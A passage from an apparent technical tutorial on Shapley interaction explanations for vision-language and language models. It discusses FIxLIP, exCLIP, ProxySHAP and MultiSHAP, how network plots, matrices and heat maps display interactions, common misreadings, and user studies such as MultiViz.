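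The pointing game uses only interactions between a patch and a word, which are all that exCLIP calculates. The insertion and deletion test needs a prediction for every set of players, and that prediction also depends on single effects and on interactions within the picture or within the caption, which exCLIP leaves out.

These missing scores matter, for example, when patches are redundant. Suppose the caption contains "elephant" and "grass", patches A and B show the same elephant, and patch C shows grass. The invented scores are +2 for "elephant" with A, +2 for "elephant" with B, +1 for "grass" with C, and −1.5 for A with B. All other scores are zero, and both words stay visible.

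| Two visible patches | Prediction without the patch pair | Prediction with the patch pair |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 2.5 |
| A and C | 3 | 3 |
| B and C | 3 | 3 |

If an explanation omits the score for A and B, we would choose the two elephant patches, although an elephant patch with the grass gives a higher similarity. The explanation would still get a perfect score in the pointing game, because every score between a word and its object has the right sign.

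Baniecki and colleagues also think the missing scores explain exCLIP's poor result, but they didn't test this directly. They could delete the single scores and the within-input pairs from a FIxLIP explanation and repeat the test. If the area between the curves shrank to exCLIP's level, this would support their account. Other differences between the methods might also contribute. For example, exCLIP follows gradients along a path from a black picture and an empty caption, whereas the test hides whole patches and words.

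The pointing game result for exCLIP is the more relevant one for someone who wants to know which part of a picture a word refers to. Predicting the effect of removing parts of the input also requires the other scores.

### Limits of FIxLIP

FIxLIP scores interactions only between pairs of players, so it spreads any larger effect over the scores for single players and pairs. In a picture of a town clock, a patch showing part of the lettering on a sign interacted strongly with another patch of the same sign and with the word "town". Baniecki and colleagues suspect a three-way interaction, which would make sense if the model needs both patches to read the word. The pair scores can't confirm this, but comparing the model's outputs for the eight ways of showing or hiding these three players could, at least for a fixed set of other visible players.

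Smaller patches greatly increase the number of players and pairs. CLIP ViT-B/16 divides a picture into 196 patches, so with a caption of 30 tokens there are 226 players and 25,425 pairs. For inputs this large, FIxLIP usually calculates single scores first and considers only pairs among the 72 players with the largest scores. This saves a lot of computation, but it can remove players that matter only in combination. In the earlier example of two features that cancel each other, both Shapley values are zero, so a filter like this could drop the features before measuring their interaction. An alternative is to keep all the players but score only the 5,880 pairs of a patch and a text token, which has the same weakness as exCLIP.

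The explanations also became less faithful as the number of players grew. In the pointing game with four objects, FIxLIP's score for SigLIP-2 fell from 0.89 with 64 patches to 0.87 with 196 and 0.85 with 256, though the 256-patch model is also larger in other ways. Baniecki and colleagues couldn't compare exCLIP on the insertion and deletion test for ViT-B/16 because its code ran out of memory on captions longer than 24 tokens.

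The published results use up to about two million similarity values per explanation. Crosswise masking makes computing this many values manageable for CLIP, but a heat map takes only about one second.

### Smaller budgets with ProxySHAP

Thies and colleagues tested whether ProxySHAP's boosted trees could produce the same kind of explanation with fewer model calls. They used 200 captioned pictures from MS COCO, with about 60 to 72 players each, and made between 1,000 and 100,000 calls to CLIP. All methods estimated second-order Faith-Banzhaf scores. For both ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, ProxySHAP gave a better trade-off than FIxLIP's regression or ProxySPEX between the number of calls and the area between the insertion and deletion curves.

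The advantage at small budgets makes sense because, with 72 players, the regression has to estimate 2,629 numbers, too many for 1,000 outputs to determine. Boosted trees don't have to list every pair and can concentrate on the players that affect the output. ProxySHAP's optional correction didn't improve the explanations and made ProxySHAP take about ten times as long. ProxySPEX was about as slow as the corrected version.

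In the main comparison, however, FIxLIP's regression used ordinary masks, which give one similarity value per call. According to Thies and colleagues, 1,000 CLIP calls with crosswise masks yield about 279,000 values for ViT-B/32 and 26,000 for ViT-B/16, far more than the number of unknown scores. In a smaller test with crosswise masks, they found ProxySHAP still useful at low budgets, especially for ViT-B/16. With a few thousand calls or more on ViT-B/32, FIxLIP's own regression may be good enough.

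That smaller test reports R², but it divides the squared error by the sum of the squared outputs, while the usual formula divides it by the sum of their squared distances from the average. If all similarities lay between 0.2 and 0.3, always guessing 0.25 would score above 0.93 with this formula and at most 0 with the usual one. The values can rank the methods against each other, but they aren't comparable with the R² values for language models.

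### Models that mix pictures and text early

Crosswise masking works only if the two encoders are separate. ViLT, a model that answers questions about pictures, feeds patches and words into the same transformer, so each combination of masks needs its own run. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) presents a method that works for both kinds of model. For each pair of an image patch and a text token, the method takes the difference of four outputs with a random set of the other patches and tokens visible, then averages this difference over the random sets. The result is a table of interactions between patches and text tokens. It does not include scores for individual patches or tokens, or for pairs within the image or within the text.

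MultiSHAP is a direct estimate with no surrogate, so it needs many calls and its scores are noisy. With 49 patches and ten text tokens there are 490 pairs. A uniformly random mask hides both members of a given pair about a quarter of the time, so the 128 masks that Wang and Wang use give only about 32 measurements per pair. This took 70 seconds per example on a laptop. They describe the scores as Shapley interactions, but their published algorithm draws all masks with equal probability and weights them equally, which gives Banzhaf interactions. (The text also mentions stratifying the masks by size, so the code may differ.)

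Each table's *synergy ratio* is the share of its total interaction that is positive. The average ratio was 0.52 for both sets of visual questions, and 0.56 and 0.54 for CLIP on two sets of captioned pictures. These averages are hard to interpret, because pure noise would give a ratio of about 0.5. The ratio also doesn't show whether an answer is right. It was 0.41 for a correct answer to "Are both dogs white?" and 0.62 for a wrong answer about the colour of a bottle top.

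Wang and Wang support their claim of faithfulness mainly with examples like these and with averages over data sets, not with predictions for new masks. Their heat maps for single words can suggest what to test, such as whether the colourful objects in the fridge caused the wrong answer about the bottle. Covering those objects and asking the question again would be a more reliable test than the pair scores.

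## Drawing, reading and using interaction explanations

A pairwise explanation has 55 scores for 10 players and 1,830 for 60, so most readers look at a drawing of it. Every drawing leaves something out, and two drawings of the same explanation can seem inconsistent.

### Types of display

| Display | How it shows the scores | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Network plot | Players as nodes, pairs as lines between them | Groups of three or more |
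| Interaction graph | Like a network plot, but one shape can join three or more nodes | Little, but it soon becomes unreadable |
| Matrix | One row and one column per player, with single scores on the diagonal | Larger groups, and where the patches lie in the picture |
| Force plot | Bars that push the output up or down from its fully masked value | Which bars involve the same player |
| Highlighted groups | Coloured words or patches, one group at a time | All other groups, including smaller ones inside the highlighted group |
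| Conditioned heat map | The pair scores of one chosen word or patch | Single scores, and pairs without the chosen player |
| Best or worst subset | The players that together give the highest or lowest predicted output | The scores themselves, and other sets that do nearly as well |

Red usually means positive and blue negative. In the network plots of Muschalik and colleagues, stronger interactions also have thicker, more opaque lines, and players with stronger individual effects have larger nodes. In one of their examples, a model values a Californian house at $162,000, and the network plot has a red line between latitude and longitude. An interaction graph of the Möbius coefficients for the same house also includes two positive interactions that a network plot can't show, one among latitude, longitude and median income, and one among those three and the age of the house.

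A matrix gives exact numbers. These are the k-SII scores for the three-word game:

| | never | fails | impress |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | −1.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| fails | 6.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| impress | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The nine cells add up to 10.5, although the model's output is 4, because the matrix lists every pair twice. A matrix of Integrated Hessians scores doesn't have this problem, since that method already splits each pair's score in half.

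Conditioned heat maps work well for pictures with captions. Baniecki and colleagues use a picture of an elephant and a white bird. Choosing the word "elephant" gives the strongest colours to the elephant's body and the word "small". Choosing the patch with the bird mostly highlights "white" and "bird". But the colours don't show a patch's total effect. If a patch has a score of −3 on its own and +2 with "elephant", the map colours it red because of the +2, although revealing the patch when only that word is visible lowers the similarity by 1.

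Separate colour scales for picture and text can also hide differences in score. In an ordinary heat map of the same example with separate scales, the bird patch and the word "elephant" both get the strongest colour. On a shared scale, the patch is paler because its score is lower.

### A network plot for nine patches

shapiq's *Explaining a Vision Transformer* divides a picture into a three-by-three grid and treats each square as a player. Nine players have 2⁹ = 512 possible masks and form 36 pairs. The tutorial estimates the scores from only 50 masks, barely more than the 45 single and pair scores. Running all 512 takes about 5 seconds at 10 milliseconds per call and removes the sampling error:

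```python
import shapiq
from shapiq_games.benchmark import ImageClassifierLocalXAI

game = ImageClassifierLocalXAI(
    model_name="vit_9_patches",
    x_explain_path="dog.jpg",
    normalize=True,
)
exact = shapiq.ExactComputer(game=game, n_players=9)
scores = exact(index="k-SII", order=2)
scores.plot_network(feature_names=[f"Patch {i}" for i in range(9)])
```

The `game` object hides squares of the image and returns the model's probability for its top class. With `normalize=True`, it subtracts the output for the fully masked image, so the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the complete and fully masked images. The next two lines run the model on every mask and calculate the chosen index. The last line draws nine nodes and the edges between them.

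The tutorial's picture is 384 by 384 pixels, so each square is 128 pixels wide. A dog's eye and nose may fall into the same square, and then the plot can't show any interaction between them.

The picture in the tutorial is random noise, and the model gives its top class a probability of only about 0.04. The method still returns a full set of scores, from +0.012 for one square to −0.003 for another. If a plot scales its colours to the largest score, the explanation for noise can look as convincing as one for a clear photograph. The caption should therefore give the model's output for both the complete and the fully masked picture.

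### Common misreadings

Kang and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures, to describe a photograph, and it answered "A dog playing with a basketball." Patches showing different parts of the dog had negative interactions, drawn as blue lines, because they overlapped as evidence, like the two documents with the same date. The blue lines don't mean that these patches count against "dog".

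The dog and the ball had positive interactions, which Kang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model recognises the dog playing with the ball, not just two objects. Their scoring method gives this some support. They score generated text by the average log-probability of the answer, so if the dog's patches affected only the word "dog" and the ball's patches only "basketball", the effects would add and the interaction would be zero.

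A negative interaction means overlap only for pairs of players that raise the output. Suppose any one of three dog patches raises the score by 3, and further patches add nothing. Each pair then has a Möbius coefficient of −3, but the triple has +3. An interaction graph would show this overlap as three blue lines and a red triangle.

The signs also reverse for players that lower the output, such as the negative adjectives in the film review. Butler and colleagues accounted for this when they looked for redundant training images in an image classifier. They searched for the most negative interaction among images of the same class as the test image, and for the most positive one in groups that included other classes.

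Another common mistake is to read a single score in the same way whether or not the display includes pairs. In the three-word game, "fails" has a Faith-Banzhaf score of −2.75, so a network plot gives it a large blue node. An ordinary heat map adds half of the word's pair scores:

−2.75 + 0.5 × (6.5 + 0.5) = +0.75

The heat map therefore colours "fails" red. Both displays are correct, but they show different quantities. The node shows the word's effect without the pair terms, and the heat map shows its average effect when each of the other words is visible half the time. In the elephant picture, the word "bird" likewise has a negative score of its own, although it interacts positively with the patch that shows the bird.

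A strong line can also come from the mask. In the earlier example where hiding any two patches lowered the output too much, every pair had an interaction of −1. A network plot of that explanation would show equally blue lines between all the patches, even empty corners. Similar lines between all the background patches therefore suggest a problem with the mask. With nine players, trying a second mask takes only about 512 more model calls, so it is worth comparing the two plots side by side. The tutorial also explains a probability, so the plot is worth repeating with log-odds.

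### How much the displayed terms explain

Most plots for long inputs show only the few strongest terms, and readers can't tell from the plot how much is missing. ProxySPEX, for example, needed about 200 Fourier coefficients for film reviews. If these were equally large, a plot of the top ten would cover 5 per cent of what the formula explains. In practice the top ten cover more, but the share varies between inputs.

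A simple rule is to report the R² of the displayed terms under every plot. To calculate it, delete every score that the plot doesn't show, refit only the constant, and predict the model's outputs on new masks. Two comparisons belong next to this number: the R² of the complete explanation and that of the best formula without interactions. A caption with invented numbers might read:

*Shown: 10 of 45 scores. They explain 62 per cent of the variation over all 512 masks. All 45 scores explain 81 per cent, and the best formula without pairs explains 55 per cent.*

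In the three-word game, the six k-SII scores in the matrix have an R² of 0.95. The three single scores and the pair "never fails" reach 0.93, so a plot can safely omit the other two pairs. But a plot showing only the line for "never fails" would have an R² of 0.16, although this is by far the largest score. The pair's +6.5 should be read together with the single scores of its two words, −1.5 and −2.5.

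Fourier coefficients don't have this problem. The Fourier term for "never fails" alone explains 71 per cent of the variation. When the displayed terms come from a surrogate, the surrogate's errors also reduce how much of the model's variation the plot explains. If ten Fourier terms account for 60 per cent of what the surrogate explains, and the surrogate explains 70 per cent of the model's variation, the plot explains 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of the model's variation.

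### What researchers have used them for

GPT-4o mini usually got the altered trolley problem wrong. Kang and colleagues recorded the logit of the correct answer, "true", so a negative score means a push towards the wrong answer. They see the negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley" as typical of the original puzzle, in which the trolley is heading for the people, and suggest that the model may be over-fitted to that version.

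The later synonym test only partly supports this. An effect that needs all four words should also disappear when only "trolley" changes, but that edit made little difference. Perhaps "tram" still triggers the model's response to the familiar puzzle, while a mask token doesn't. In that case, the interaction would correctly describe the effect of masking but wrongly predict the effect of an ordinary edit.

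Baniecki and colleagues explained CLIP's similarity score for a photograph and a caption that mentions a doll and two parking meters. The strongest interaction linked the word "doll" to an image patch showing the word "dollar". They say the model could be called right for the wrong reasons.

This is one picture, with no reported follow-up test. Painting over "dollar" would show how much the similarity depends on the printed word. Replacing "doll" with "toy" in the caption would help show whether the shared letters matter. If they do, the patch's interaction should be much weaker with "toy" than with "doll".

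**Metaphors.** *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions* (Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) covers natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text follows from another. The researchers added each metaphor's source and target domains to metaphorical texts from an existing dataset. In "rising crime", for example, the source domain could be upward movement and the target domain crime. They tested language models with and without worked examples in the prompt, and used Shapley values and interactions to assess how well the models interpreted the metaphors. Adding the domains often improved performance.

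An improvement alone doesn't show that a model used the domains to understand the metaphor, since they might just be extra hints about the topic. The interaction between the two domains can help separate these cases. It should be negative if both give the same hint and positive if each is useful only with the other.

**Pruning attention heads.** Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to decide which attention heads to keep in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The players were the 96 heads in three consecutive layers, and v(S) was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history when the heads in those layers outside S were set to zero. They measured v(S) for 5,000 random sets, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They then fitted ProxySPEX and LASSO to the results and searched each fitted formula for the best set of a given size.

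On the 111 remaining questions, the heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen with LASSO and the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. This held for early, middle and late layers and for three numbers of heads. The test is useful because the questions were new and no one had to interpret a plot. But it covers only one school subject and one model, and each question changes accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance.

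Interactions within a layer also accounted for more of the variation in later layers. Part of this effect may come from the mask, because the researchers compensated for removed heads by scaling up the combined output of the remaining heads in the same layer. Removing one head therefore gives the others more weight, just as blocking attention to "the" and "film" gave "excellent" more weight in the earlier example. But the scaling rule was the same in every layer, so it doesn't by itself explain the increase with depth.

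### Do people understand models better with interactions?

Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) used *MultiViz*, a tool for models that combine several kinds of input, such as pictures and text, to test whether interaction displays help people predict a model's output. Some participants saw only which parts of each input mattered. Others also saw interactions between the inputs, such as which parts of a picture interacted with a chosen word. The complete tool added other displays, such as similar examples from the dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions and the spread between participants.

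| Task | Single scores | With interactions | Complete tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about pictures | 55.0 ± 0.0 | 65.0 ± 5.0 | 81.7 ± 2.9 |
| Film genres | 50.0 ± 13.2 | 53.7 ± 7.6 | 65.0 ± 5.0 |
| Sentiment in videos | 71.7 ± 17.6 | 76.7 ± 10.4 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

People did better with interactions on all three tasks, but the study was very small, with three people making 20 predictions each for every result. In total, the groups with single scores got about 106 of 180 predictions right, and the groups with interactions about 117. (The 53.7 per cent is probably a misprint for 53.3, which is 32 correct answers out of 60.) Different people took part in each condition, so one or two careful participants could account for the difference. The study also had no group that saw random interactions, which would have shown whether the content of the display mattered.

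Baniecki and colleagues cite this work as extensive evidence that pairwise displays are necessary for understanding complex models of this kind. The results support only the weaker claim that such displays may help. Participants also didn't have to interpret positive and negative pair scores like those in a network plot, because MultiViz picks out interactions mainly by the size of a second derivative.

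Other parts of the tool seem to have helped more. For the videos, adding similar examples raised the share of correct predictions from 78.3 to 100 per cent, and participants said in interviews that these examples were particularly useful. More detail didn't always help. For questions about pictures, showing which inputs activated the model's internal features lowered the share of correct predictions from 65.0 to 61.7 per cent, a difference of two answers. Liang and colleagues warn that too much information may overwhelm users, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single scores.

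In a separate test, ten people sorted a model's mistakes into failures to perceive an input, failures to connect the inputs, and failures in the final prediction. Those who used MultiViz agreed with one another far more than those who saw no visualisation. On questions about pictures, agreement was 0.60 with MultiViz and 0.14 without it, where 1 is perfect agreement. But no one knew the correct categories, so a persuasive display could have led everyone to the same wrong answer. The comparison also tested the whole tool, not just the interaction explanations.

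The debugging case has a clearer result, because the researchers found the cause of the errors. LXMERT, a transformer that answers questions about pictures, was right on only 5.5 per cent of the questions where the correct or predicted answer was "blue". Three people used MultiViz to examine the internal features that were most active when the model made mistakes, and found that two of the top five related to colour. The model often connected the words with the right objects but named the wrong colour. Liang and colleagues checked the code and found that a widely used version of the software swapped the red and blue channels of each picture before the model received it.
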